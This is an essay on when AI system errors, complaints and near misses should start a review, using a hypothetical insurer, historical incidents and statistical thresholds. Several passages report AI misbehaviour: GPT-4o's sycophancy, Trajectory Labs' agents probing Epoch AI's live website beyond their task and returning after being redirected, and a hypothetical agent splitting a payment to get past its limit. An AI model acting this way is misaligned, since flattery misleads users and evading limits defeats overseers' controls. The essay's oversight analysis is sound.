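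When the agency eventually reviewed an early batch of 22,427 cases that MiDAS had decided alone, it found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. By August 2017 it had re-examined 62,784 cases. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which a person had played some part. The 44% figure doesn't measure automation bias, because staff may have seen a different mix of cases. But if the agency had reviewed only the fully automated cases, it would have left nearly 10,000 people wrongly accused.

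Even a small random sample of decided cases could have exposed an error rate like that in its first week. The insurer should regularly reread some claims that nobody has corrected, including some from the fast-payment queue, which handlers rarely open. It needs a larger sample to find rarer faults. If the sample suggests 80 errors a month and handlers made 20 overrides in that time, the insurer can also estimate what share of errors its handlers catch.

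### Complaints and hunches

Complaints about an AI system are often vague, and the people who receive them may have metrics that look fine. AI developers have faced this problem several times since 2025.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on a Sunday night to reduce the damage and began a full rollback the next day.

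OpenAI later acknowledged that, before the release, some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company went ahead because automated evaluations looked good and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting those results over the testers' judgement.

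Hindsight makes this criticism too easy. Testers may have found other models slightly off that went on to cause no trouble, and without knowing how often that happened, nobody can say how good a warning the comment was. The weakness in OpenAI's numbers is clearer, because none of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy, so good results did not address the testers' concern. Users' approval was misleading, since people tend to like flattery. OpenAI believed that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had helped to cause the problem.

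A comment like the testers' justifies spending an afternoon with them to ask what felt off and write ten prompts to test it, though it is too weak to justify stopping a release every time. The insurer should do the same when a handler says that the fraud queue "feels different this month".

In early August 2025, users began to report that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first reports were hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, after the reports had continued and become more frequent, and found three separate infrastructure bugs.

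The first bug affected few requests at first, which explains much of the delay. From 5 August, it sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to the wrong kind of server. A later change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The other two bugs arrived late in the month and had different symptoms, so the complaints didn't seem to share a cause. Anthropic also noted that its privacy controls had slowed the work, because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported.

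Something similar happened the next spring. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three unrelated changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that affected different portions of traffic at different times. The underlying model had not changed. Willison (2026) highlighted one change, which was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn, and Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic had fixed all three faults by 20 April and reset its subscribers' usage limits, but some users had already cancelled. Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

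A single count of all complaints is a poor way to detect faults like these. The home insurer would have the same problem if an update made the system misread one brand of invoice that appears in 50 claims a month. Those claims usually produce one override a month. If they produced six after the update, the monthly total would rise from 20 to 25, which is well within the normal range. But six overrides among those 50 claims would occur by chance in fewer than one month in a thousand. The insurer should therefore keep separate counts by claim type and model version. Separate counts produce more false alarms, but with 20 groups of that size and a threshold of six, the insurer would expect only about one false alarm every nine years.

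Counting complaints separately might have helped Anthropic spot its faults sooner, but a company can only split complaints by features it records. It can't use the insurer's method if users don't say which version they were using and its engineers can't read the logs.

### Letting frontline staff start the review

Counts of overrides, reversed decisions and complaints don't help detect a fault that one doctor has noticed once. Mui and colleagues propose a review process for clinical AI in which a single report from a clinician can start a review, as can chart reviews, audits and monitoring. The intake form requires only what a busy doctor or nurse would know, and investigators look for the technical details later.

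A case qualifies if AI plausibly contributed to it, even if the reporter can't prove that AI was at fault. Cases in which the clinician used a consumer chatbot that the hospital hadn't approved also qualify, and the reviewers would treat these as failures of governance as well as of the model.

One illustrative case concerns methotrexate, a drug that patients with arthritis take once a week and that can kill if taken daily. The patient's medication history had not transferred properly, and the AI system based its recommendation on a pill bottle from outside the clinic that pointed to daily doses. Blaming either the system or the clinician who relied on it would leave the faulty transfer unfixed, and blaming the clinician would also leave the system unchanged. Mui and colleagues use the term *tool-in-loop attribution* for tracing where the risk entered and how it spread. Here it leads to a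 fixed rule that checks how often the patient takes the drug, a pharmacist's review of risky refills, and monitoring of similar refills.

The insurer could copy the form almost unchanged. A handler who overrides the system would tick a box marked "this could happen to other claims" and add a sentence explaining why. But handlers can only report mistakes they notice, and the automation-bias experiments suggest that people often miss them. Frontline reports can therefore supplement the random sample but can't replace it.

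### How wide a review one correction justifies

Suppose the handler ticks the box. The insurer now has one wrong decision and has to choose which others to check.

A London court case shows how much depends on that choice. In June 2025 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), acting for Romanian courts seeking two people's extradition, filed a document that relied on two cases that do not exist, *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*. A barrister's document repeated them nine days later, and nobody noticed when another judge gave permission for the appeals. The defence team raised the matter in February 2026, a week before the hearing. The judge, Sweeting (2026), described the CPS's response in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*. The CPS said that the citations had probably come from generative AI, but that the critical failing was that a lawyer had not checked them.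 Senior managers then reviewed 78 other cases by the same lawyer, found no similar problems, and concluded that the risk of a repeat was low.

An opinion article published by Apolitical, a network for public servants, calls this a proportionate response but argues that it answered a narrow question. Checking one person's cases can show whether that person repeated the error, but not whether colleagues use the same workflow, or whether the next invented case would be caught by a control or only by luck.

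The article is right, and even on the narrow question the 78 cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Sweeting does not record how many of them involved AI. If the lawyer used AI in only ten, the managers checked only ten AI-assisted cases. Even if all 78 involved AI and the managers picked them at random, finding no errors would still be consistent with an error in nearly 4% of that lawyer's AI-assisted cases.

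The CPS would probably have done better to spend most of its effort checking other users of the same tool. It had good reason to look at the lawyer too, since it believed that careless checking was the cause. But an invented citation is unusually quick to find, because a clerk can search for a case in a legal database in a minute or two. The CPS could have checked the citations in every recent submission from its Extradition Unit and read in full only the submissions with citations that failed the check.

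The review should cover any decisions that might share the error's cause, which nobody knows at first. The insurer could begin by rereading the one file, which takes 20 minutes. If the reason for the error might apply elsewhere, the reviewer draws ten other burst-pipe claims, ten claims that the same model version handled that week, and ten that the same handler passed without an override. Rereading all 30 takes ten hours. If three of the burst-pipe claims were decided wrongly and the other two groups contain no errors, the reviewer goes on to the rest of the burst-pipe claims. If none of the three groups contains an error, the review ends.

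The CPS also had to correct its own review and apologise again in June 2026. Its March letter to the court had said that its barristers did not notice the false citations until the defence raised them. In fact, the junior barrister had been unable to find the cases and had told the CPS shortly before the defence did. The mistake mattered because the CPS had planned, among other steps, to raise the supposed failure with the barristers, and a reviewer who is wrong about how an error was found may try to fix the one check that worked.

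### When a correction does not hold

If a fault comes back after a fix, the people who fixed it misunderstood the cause or dealt with only part of it. They may also have told everyone the problem was over, so staff may be less alert than before.

In October 2026, for example, AI agents run by Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI models, went beyond their assigned task and probed the website of the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three such events and reports that the agents accessed no private data. According to Neely's (2026) summary in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Trajectory redirected the agents to a local copy of the site, but they returned to the live one twice. Oversight had also lapsed while a manager was on medical leave.

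Each return to the live site should have started a review, even though a test of actual harm would not have required one, because it was evidence that the safeguard Trajectory was relying on did not work. The review should cover both the agents' behaviour and the fix, including what the fix's designers assumed, whether anyone tested it, and who was monitoring afterwards.

It can be hard to tell whether a fault has come back. After Anthropic's fixes in April 2026, Fortune quoted a user who still found Claude Code "barely usable". The user might have run into an old fault or a new one, or might have stopped trusting the product and become impatient with it. A developer can tell these apart only if it recorded what each fix was supposed to change.

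When the insurer closes a review, the owner can record the fault, the fix and the date in a line or two. For example, the owner might write that the system confused two account numbers on the redesigned form and that a new check went live on 4 May. If a handler catches the same confusion on 20 May, that one case triggers a full review, whatever the monthly count, and the reviewers include someone who did not design the check.

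## What a near miss is and what it is evidence of

A near miss is an event in which harm was possible but did not happen. Nobody is pressing for action afterwards, unlike after an override or an appeal, when at least one person disagrees with the system and wants something done. The insurer therefore needs a reason to spend reviewers' time on a near miss, and the usual reason is that the event is a warning. How good a warning it is depends partly on what the insurer counts as a near miss.

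### Four definitions

Aviation has the most developed definition. Annex 13, the international standard for investigating air accidents, defines a *serious incident* as one whose circumstances indicate "a high probability of an accident". It adds that an accident and a serious incident differ "only in the result". *30 years of investigating serious incidents*, from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), repeats that phrase.

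"High probability" leaves a lot to judgement, so in 2020 the standard gained a two-step test. *Classifying Serious Incidents Based on Attachment C of Annex 13* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2022) explains the test. The investigator first asks whether the event could credibly have become an accident, then looks at the defences that had not yet failed. The event is an ordinary incident if several of these would have had to fail together to cause an accident, and a serious one if few or none remained or only luck prevented the accident. Suppose two aircraft are on a collision course. If both have equipment that tells the pilots how to steer clear, and the pilots follow it, the event is probably an ordinary incident. If the aircraft pass within 100 feet of each other before air traffic control notices, it is serious.

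The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) uses a broader term, *AI hazard*, for an event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm. Because a circumstance is enough, a payment system with no spending limit is a hazard before it has paid anyone. Wei and Heim define a hazard more narrowly, as a condition of the system. It becomes a "situation" once exposed to the outside world, and a near miss is an event that could then have caused harm but didn't.

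The newest definition comes from voluntary guidance that the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which also defines a control incident, describes a *control near-miss* as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". Under this definition, a near miss is a case where an agent nearly got past its controls, whether or not anyone would have been harmed. The guidance tells developers to set criteria and severity scores for near misses, and to be able to stop an agent quickly when they detect one. It leaves further work on severity scores for later.

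### Three hard cases

Suppose the home insurer has given its system a payment limit of $5,000. The definitions give different results for three events in which nobody loses money.

| Event | Aviation's test | OECD | Wei and Heim | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system tries to send $60,000 to a stranger, and the payment software blocks it | Ordinary incident if other checks stood behind the block, serious if not | Hazard | Near miss | Probably a near miss |
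| Someone has switched the limit off by mistake. The $60,000 goes out but bounces because the stranger's account has closed | Serious incident | Hazard | Near miss | Control incident |
| The limit is off, and the system pays a customer $6,000 that the insurer really did owe | Ordinary incident | Hazard, because the missing limit could do harm later | No near miss, but the missing limit is a hazard | Control incident, if the breach counts as significant |

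The blocked payment is the most contested case, because a manager can fairly say that the safeguard did its job. Aviation's test handles this case best. If a clerk and the bank's own name check stood behind the block, all three would have had to fail before the insurer lost money, and it can just record and count the event. If the block was the last barrier, a single software fault would have cost the insurer $60,000, and it should find out why the system attempted the payment.

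The $6,000 payment went to the right person in the right amount, so it is hardly a near miss in the ordinary sense. But it shows that a control had failed, so it belongs on the insurer's list of events that always start a review. For all other events, the insurer would do well to record near misses under Wei and Heim's broad definition and use the number of remaining defences to decide how seriously to take each one.

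### The argument for reviewing harmless events

The case for spending time on events that hurt nobody rests on four premises:

1. Near misses have the same causes as accidents.
2. They happen more often than accidents, so an organisation can learn from them sooner.
3. Without a rule that requires a review, people take them as a sign of safety.
4. Reviewing them leads to fixes that prevent harm.

If near misses and accidents have different causes, an organisation could eliminate its near misses and have just as many accidents. Knowing the causes is no use if reviews never lead to fixes. Managers' tendency to feel reassured by near misses justifies a fixed rule for reviewing them, since managers who interpreted them correctly could choose which ones to investigate.

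### Do near misses and accidents share causes?

The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance man whose *Industrial Accident Prevention* appeared in 1931. Heinrich estimated that of every 330 workplace accidents of the same kind, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many concluded that reducing the number of accidents at the base would also reduce the number of major injuries.

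Nobody has been able to check Heinrich's numbers, because the original records are missing. The bigger problem is that a ratio doesn't show what causes accidents. A factory might have 300 paper cuts for each explosion, but preventing paper cuts would not prevent the next explosion. BP's Texas City refinery had a good record on personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 workers there in 2005. Managers had learned little about whether the plant could contain its fuel by counting injuries from slips and falls.

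The important claim is the *common-cause hypothesis*, that near misses and accidents arise in the same ways, however many near misses there are for each accident. Wright examined the earlier evidence in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* and concluded that researchers had never tested the hypothesis properly, because they had confused causes with severity and frequency.

Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf then published a direct test, *Accident versus near miss causation* (2004). They sorted British railway events into those that injured or killed someone, those that did damage and those that did neither, and compared how often each of 21 types of cause appeared. Only three types differed significantly between the groups. In *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (2007), Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf studied Dutch trains that had passed signals at danger and found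 that accidents and near misses had the same pattern of causes.

This is decent evidence for railways, but a study that finds no significant difference may have too few events to detect one. The comparison also depends on how the researchers sort causes, since broad categories such as "inattention" will make almost any two events look alike. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, frame the hypothesis in terms of similar networks of factors, which seems a better fit for complicated systems. For example, a wrong payment might happen only when a confusing form, a hurried clerk and a model that misreads sevens occur together, and a review that finds only one of these has missed most of the cause.

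The insurer can therefore expect to learn about wrong payments from payments that somebody stopped just in time, but not much from misspelt customer names, however many it collects.

### How much sooner do near misses teach?

The easiest premise to accept is that near misses are more common than accidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Suppose the insurer's system makes about two dangerous payment errors a month, and staff or luck stop 49 of every 50 before they do harm. The insurer would see a harmful error roughly every two years, and by then it would have had 49 harmless ones to study.

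In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), organisation theorists James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz argue that an organisation that rarely has disasters can't learn much from its own history. They suggest that it also study its "near-histories", the things that almost happened. They note that this evidence can be ambiguous, because when a pilot avoids a collision, the event shows both that the danger is real and that pilots can avoid collisions.

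A high ratio also makes each near miss less informative. If only one error in 300 does harm, a single near miss is weak evidence that an accident is coming, and reviewing all 300 in full may take more work than preventing the accident justifies. The premise supports paying attention to near misses as a group, which is why organisations set numerical thresholds for repeat events.

### How a lucky escape becomes reassurance

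Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants read about a manager who had made poor decisions, such as skipping a review, while running an unmanned space mission. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third only luck kept a design flaw from ruining it. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission had failed. Baron and Hershey found the same outcome bias in judgements of surgeons, but Dillon and Tinsley's participants knew that luck had saved the mission in the third version.

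Dillon and Tinsley also had participants decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might wreck it. People who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive on than people who did not, although both groups had the same forecast. This result is more serious for a claims office because it concerns how people make their next decision rather than how they judge the last one.

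How someone describes the event can reverse the effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin used scenarios about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The insurer's incident form could use this finding. "Clerk stopped payment, no loss" and "$90,000 was ten minutes from leaving for a stranger's account" are both accurate, but the second is more likely to get someone to look at the form on which the system confuses two account numbers.

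These were hypothetical choices by people with little at stake. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes something similar in a real organisation. On several space shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each time the shuttle returned safely, and engineers and managers at NASA and its contractor gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed and all seven astronauts aboard *Challenger* died. Vaughan called the process the *normalisation of deviance*. In her account, nobody had to break a rule for it to happen. The managers followed their usual safety procedures at every step, and kept recording that the last flight had been fine.

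It is rational to be somewhat reassured when a series of near misses does no harm. But if each near miss had an independent 10% chance of doing harm, the chance of ten in a row without harm would still be 35% (0.9^10). A team that has had ten near misses without harm may therefore have been running a serious risk.

Suppose the insurer starts out thinking it equally likely that each near miss carries a 10% or a 1% chance of harm, which averages 5.5%. Ten near misses without harm are about two and a half times as likely if the true figure is 1% as if it is 10%. After seeing ten, the insurer should lower the probability of the 10% figure from 50% to 28%, which brings the average chance of harm down to 3.5%. But if those ten happened in two months, when the insurer is used to two a month, the yearly rate of near misses has risen from 24 to 60, and the expected number of harmful events has risen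 from 1.3 a year to 2.1. People who feel reassured by the ten harmless outcomes are overlooking the increase in near misses.

### Do reviews lead to fixes?

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007 in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). They found that an airline's safety improved after accidents, whether its own or another airline's, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They found no improvement after near misses without a clear sign of danger.

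This fits the hurricane experiments, though it is a statistical comparison and can't show what the airlines did internally. Airlines apparently needed no help to learn from frightening events, which suggests that a formal trigger would help most with dull events that nobody would otherwise discuss, such as the fifth payment in a month that a clerk quietly corrected.

A falling count of near misses is poor evidence that reviews are working. Staff may be having fewer close calls, or they may have stopped reporting them. If an insurer rewards its claims team for a low count, the team will probably report fewer near misses, whether or not fewer occur.

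### The collision near Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and the helicopter was following a published route that crossed beneath the runway's approach path. A helicopter flying over the river's eastern shoreline at the route's ceiling of 200 feet would have passed about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent.

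Investigators later found a long record of close encounters. The table uses figures from NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the US accident investigation agency. (The number 85 appears twice by coincidence.)

| Record | What it contained | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85 close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and a data-sharing programme run by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
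| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 close calls, March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA |
| NASA's confidential reporting system | 33 close calls, 1988 to 2024 | Public |
| Airliners' collision-avoidance systems | 78 orders to climb, descend or level off because of a helicopter, 2021 to 2024 | Airlines and the data-sharing programme |
| Radar, October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 encounters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, 85 of them within 1,500 feet and 200 feet | FAA and the data-sharing programme |
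| Army near-miss reports | None near the airport, October 2019 to February 2025 | Army |

Pilots near the airport often agreed to keep clear of another aircraft by eye, and the radar counts do not show when they had done so. Many of the 15,214 encounters may therefore have been routine passes by crews who could see each other. The 85 closest are harder to dismiss. If each had carried a 1% chance of collision, there would still have been a 43% chance that all 85 ended safely. The true risk was probably lower, but nobody could have concluded from three years without a collision that it was low enough.

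The FAA had software meant to pick out risky encounters between aircraft. It flagged 874 around DCA between June 2022 and May 2025, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), testimony by the NTSB's chairwoman that reproduces the report's analysis. FAA staff reviewed the flagged encounters and classified none as a near midair collision. Their reviews were subjective and dealt mostly with whether someone had broken a regulation. Separating aircraft by eye was allowed, so a dangerous pass could be entirely legal. A review that looks only for broken rules will miss any hazard the rules permit.

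The FAA defines a near midair collision as an incident in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other, creating the possibility of a collision, or in which a flight crew reports that a collision hazard existed. In data from January 2018 to February 2025, NTSB analysts found 348 encounters at 500 feet or less between helicopters on two of the routes and aeroplanes using the airport. But the FAA had no standard way of tracking close encounters, and nobody routinely added them up.

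The danger was greatest just before landing, but airliners' collision-avoidance systems do not order evasive manoeuvres below 900 feet during a descent because they would produce too many false alarms near the ground. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, required pilots to report such orders but not the milder traffic alerts that continue at lower altitudes, so a conflict just before landing triggered no mandatory report to the airline. The airport also had fewer evasive orders than average, with 13.9 per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7 nationally, so anyone who ranked airports by that measure would have investigated others first.

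The Army knew even less. It did not collect flight data from its helicopters for safety purposes, and pilots in the brigade concerned had filed no hazard reports in the previous year. In the 13 months ending the day after the collision, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of the route went above the altitude limit at least once. Vaughan's term "normalised deviance" doesn't quite fit these flights, because the Army did not know they were breaking the limit. It fits the control tower better, where Homendy describes a "make it work" attitude that had become routine among controllers as traffic grew, and a gradual drift in practice after years of relying on pilots to see and avoid each other.

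Some people had recognized the danger years before the two aircraft collided, without the hindsight that helps an investigator find warnings about the spot. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers at the airport formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing that section of the route. They repeated the proposal in later years and remembered getting no explanation of why managers had not adopted it. They also asked for the danger spots to be marked on pilots' charts. The FAA refused, saying that "hotspots are associated with ground or surface movement".

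The airport's controllers had carried out a fairly good near-miss review but had no power to act on it. An FAA order required annual reviews of the helicopter route charts, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had done them for Washington. The NTSB's probable cause finding included the placement of the route, the FAA's failure to regularly review the routes and the available data, the FAA's failure to act on recommendations, and the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet.

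There is one small piece of evidence that better information would have helped. A helicopter operator did not know that its aircraft had been setting off airliners' collision alarms, because nobody had an established duty to tell it. When it found out, it changed its procedures.

After the collision, the threshold for attention dropped sharply. FOX 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport* describes an encounter on 1 May 2025 in which an Army helicopter and an airliner came within 0.4 miles sideways and 200 feet vertically of each other. The encounter got its own federal investigation. By distance alone, it would have been one of about 390 such encounters in an average month before the collision, and not among the closest. The investigators may have had other reasons to take it up, including the helicopter's unexpected climb. Still, it's hard to believe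 the same encounter would have drawn as much attention a year earlier.

### What changes when the system is an AI

None of these studies involved AI systems, but their findings about people probably apply nearly as well here, since the insurer's managers are as open to false reassurance as NASA's were. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that each satisfactory use of an AI system can increase people's reliance on it faster than the evidence warrants, while severe failures are too rare to correct this. They call the gap between reliance and evidence *calibration debt*. They offer this as a framework and do not measure it, but the rover experiment makes it plausible.

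The question of shared causes is easier to settle for AI because a reviewer can rerun a near miss with a safeguard removed, which is impossible with a near collision between aircraft. The insurer can run the invoice that produced the wrong account number through a test copy of the system without the clerk's check and see where the money would have gone. It can then run 100 similar invoices to find out how common the fault is. The method has limits, because a model may answer differently on each run and an agent's surroundings can be hard to recreate. But it lets a reviewer test the common-cause hypothesis for a single fault, whereas railway researchers could only test it statistically, across many incidents.

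Many copies of an AI system can also share the same fault. Suppose 200 insurers use the same vendor's system, and each has two near misses a month, each with a 1% chance of causing harm. A single insurer would wait about four years, on average, for its first harmful case, but the 200 together would average four a month. Each insurer's own records would give it good reason to feel safe, and only someone who could see all the records would notice the warning, as at Reagan airport.

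Copies also make a clean record less reassuring. The 35% figure assumed that the ten near misses were independent. Ten near misses in which the same model misread the same brand of invoice are closer to one observation than to ten. They may all have ended harmlessly for the same reason, such as a bank that rejects that kind of wrong number. If the bank changes its software, all errors of that kind will lose this protection at once.

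A safeguard that works is less reassuring with agents than in aviation, because two aircraft on a collision course are not searching for a gap in the collision-avoidance system. An agent that meets a blocked payment may try another route to finish its task, and under the US guidance, developers should expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in security. If the insurer's system responds to the block by splitting the $60,000 into 12 payments of $5,000, the error still happens in another form. A reviewer should therefore read what the agent did after the block, not just the log entry that records it.

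Fixes can spread faster too. The FAA would have had to redraw a route and the Army to retrain its pilots, while a vendor can correct all 200 insurers' systems in an afternoon, though a faulty update could spread to all of them just as quickly.

### Sharing near misses between companies

Several researchers want AI near misses reported to a common body because each company sees only its own. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties proposed a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive scheme modelled on aviation's. Public databases of AI incidents rely on media reports, and journalists seldom hear about near misses.

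Aviation's scheme has received more than two million reports since the 1970s. NASA runs it on behalf of the FAA, so pilots do not have to confess to their own regulator. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would take part as readily. When US railways copied the model, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and the labour unions that help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes barely exist in the AI industry. Legal protection might help, since 72% of physicians in one survey said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

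The Washington collision suggests a further problem. Pilots and controllers had reported close encounters for years, in several systems, including the one AI researchers want to copy, but there was no common measure of "too close" and nobody had a duty to count the events and respond. The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, create a public database of such encounters, and notify everyone involved in an event while the relevant data still exist.

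Both recommendations would suit AI systems. For claims software, a near miss could be defined objectively as any attempted payment above the system's limit or to an account that doesn't match the customer's name. A computer can count those without anyone deciding how worrying they were. Prompt notice matters because, if one insurer takes four months to tell the vendor about a near miss, other insurers that delete detailed logs after 90 days will no longer be able to check whether the same thing happened to them that week.

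## How many near misses should start a review

A $90,000 payment to the wrong account deserves a review even if a clerk stops it. A single $60 overpayment doesn't, but after enough of them the home insurer should suspect a fault. It has to decide in advance how many are enough, based mostly on how often such events normally happen and how bad they could be.

### A rule already in force

European financial firms already work to such a number. DORA makes them report major computer incidents. An incident is normally major if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two thresholds, such as lasting more than 24 hours or affecting more than 10% of the clients who use the service. Article 8(2) of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) covers firms that keep having the same small incident. Several minor incidents count as one major incident if:

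- they happen at least twice within six months;
- they have the same apparent root cause;
- together they meet the criteria for a major incident.

All but the smallest firms have to check for such groups every month. The European Commission says recurring incidents can indicate significant weaknesses in how a firm manages incidents and risk.

Suppose a fault makes a bank's app show wrong balances to 7% of its clients for 14 hours in February, and to a different 6% for 13 hours in May. Neither incident crosses a threshold. If both came from the same faulty update, they add up to 27 hours and 13% of clients, and the bank has a major incident to report. (The article leaves open whether a firm should add hours and clients in this way, but it is the natural reading.)

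Under the six-month limit, two incidents seven months apart don't count together, however similar they are. A fault in an insurer's annual renewal letters could recur every January for a decade without reaching the threshold. It would be better to keep counting an incident until somebody has fixed the cause and confirmed that the fix works.

A threshold of two near misses is also too low for a busy AI system. If one near miss a month is normal, there is a 98% chance of at least two in any six months. But if such an event normally happens once in five years, the chance of two within six months is about 0.5%, so a second one is a strong warning.

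Nobody can be sure that two incidents share a root cause until they have investigated both, which is a problem when the rule for starting an investigation depends on a shared cause. The word "apparent" helps, because a reasonable first guess is then enough. But it also makes it easy for a manager who doesn't want a review to avoid one, since two incidents rarely look identical.

The requirement that the incidents together meet the major-incident criteria matters most for near misses. Those criteria measure effects that occurred, so 50 payments that clerks stopped in time would count as zero. The insurer could keep the structure of the rule but add up possible losses instead. Five stopped payments of $1,200 with one apparent cause would then count as $6,000, which is above the $5,000 loss that starts a review of a single event. A computer can do the adding, so the insurer has no reason to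 wait for a monthly check.

### A threshold based on chance

The alternative is to ask how often chance alone would produce a given count. If near misses happen independently of each other at a steady average rate, their number in a month follows a *Poisson distribution*. With an average of λ a month, the probability of exactly k is e^(−λ)λ^k/k!. For an average of one a month, this gives:

| Near misses in a month | Probability |
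|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% |
| 1 | 36.8% |
| 2 | 18.4% |
| 3 | 6.1% |
| 4 or more | 1.9% |

A rule that starts a review at four near misses would therefore produce a false alarm about once every four and a half years. But if the insurer sorts its near misses into 50 categories, each averaging one a month, it should expect about one false alarm every month, because each category has a 1.9% chance of producing one. At 12 hours for a full review, these false alarms would take up more than 130 hours a year.

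Raising the threshold to five reduces the false alarms to about two a year across all 50 categories, but the insurer then takes longer to notice real changes. If the rate in one category doubles, the insurer notices after an average of seven months with a threshold of four and 19 months with a threshold of five.

The insurer's staff usually stop two bad payments a month, and in one month they stopped five. With an average of two, chance alone produces five or more in about one month in 19. That justifies an hour checking whether the five had anything in common, but the count alone is weak grounds for a full review.

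### Adding up small excesses

A monthly threshold applies to each month separately, so it can miss a sustained rise. Three near misses in each of March, April and May would never reach a threshold of four, although nine in three months is a lot when the usual number is three. The *cumulative-sum chart*, which the British statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, solves this by carrying the excess forward from month to month.

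The insurer starts with a running total of zero. Each month it adds the number of near misses and subtracts 1.5, which is halfway between the normal rate of one a month and the doubled rate of two that it wants to catch. If the total falls below zero, the insurer resets it to zero so that earlier quiet months don't offset a later rise in near misses. It opens a review when the total reaches 4.

| Month | Near misses | Change in total | Running total |
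|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| February | 3 | +1.5 | 2.0 |
| March | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| April | 3 | +1.5 | 3.0 |
| May | 2 | +0.5 | 3.5 |
| June | 2 | +0.5 | 4.0 |

The chart raises an alarm in June, after 13 near misses in half a year when about six were expected, even though no month has four.

With these settings, chance alone sets off the chart about once in ten years. If the rate doubles, the chart takes seven and a half months on average to raise an alarm. It gives fewer than half as many false alarms as the rule of four in a month, but takes about two weeks longer to detect the doubling. The chart is worse at catching a sudden jump, because five near misses in one month add only 3.5 to the total. An insurer that worries about sudden faults could use both the chart and the monthly rule, and accept a few more false alarms.

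### When the system handles more work

Suppose the insurer buys a competitor and its claims rise from 1,000 a month to 5,000. If the system is as reliable as before, a category that averaged one near miss a month will now average five. A threshold of four would then start a review in nearly three months out of four.

As with overrides, the threshold has to rise with the volume of claims, but less than proportionally. If the average rises from one near miss a month to five, a month with 11 or more is about as unusual as a month with four or more was before, so the threshold rises from four to 11, not to the 20 that a proportional increase would give. Larger organisations can also detect change more easily, because a doubled rate is much easier to see when the average count is five than when it is one.

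The best measure of volume is the number of times the event could have happened. For payments to wrong accounts, this is the number of payments rather than the number of claims, because the insurer sends no money when it refuses a claim.

### What counts as the same near miss

To apply any of the rules so far, somebody must first sort the events into groups. Suppose that of the five stopped payments, two came from the redesigned form on which the system confuses two account numbers, two from one brand of invoice, and one from a clerk's typing error. The payments form one group of five if they are sorted by what happened, but three smaller groups if they are sorted by cause, and none of those three would start a review.

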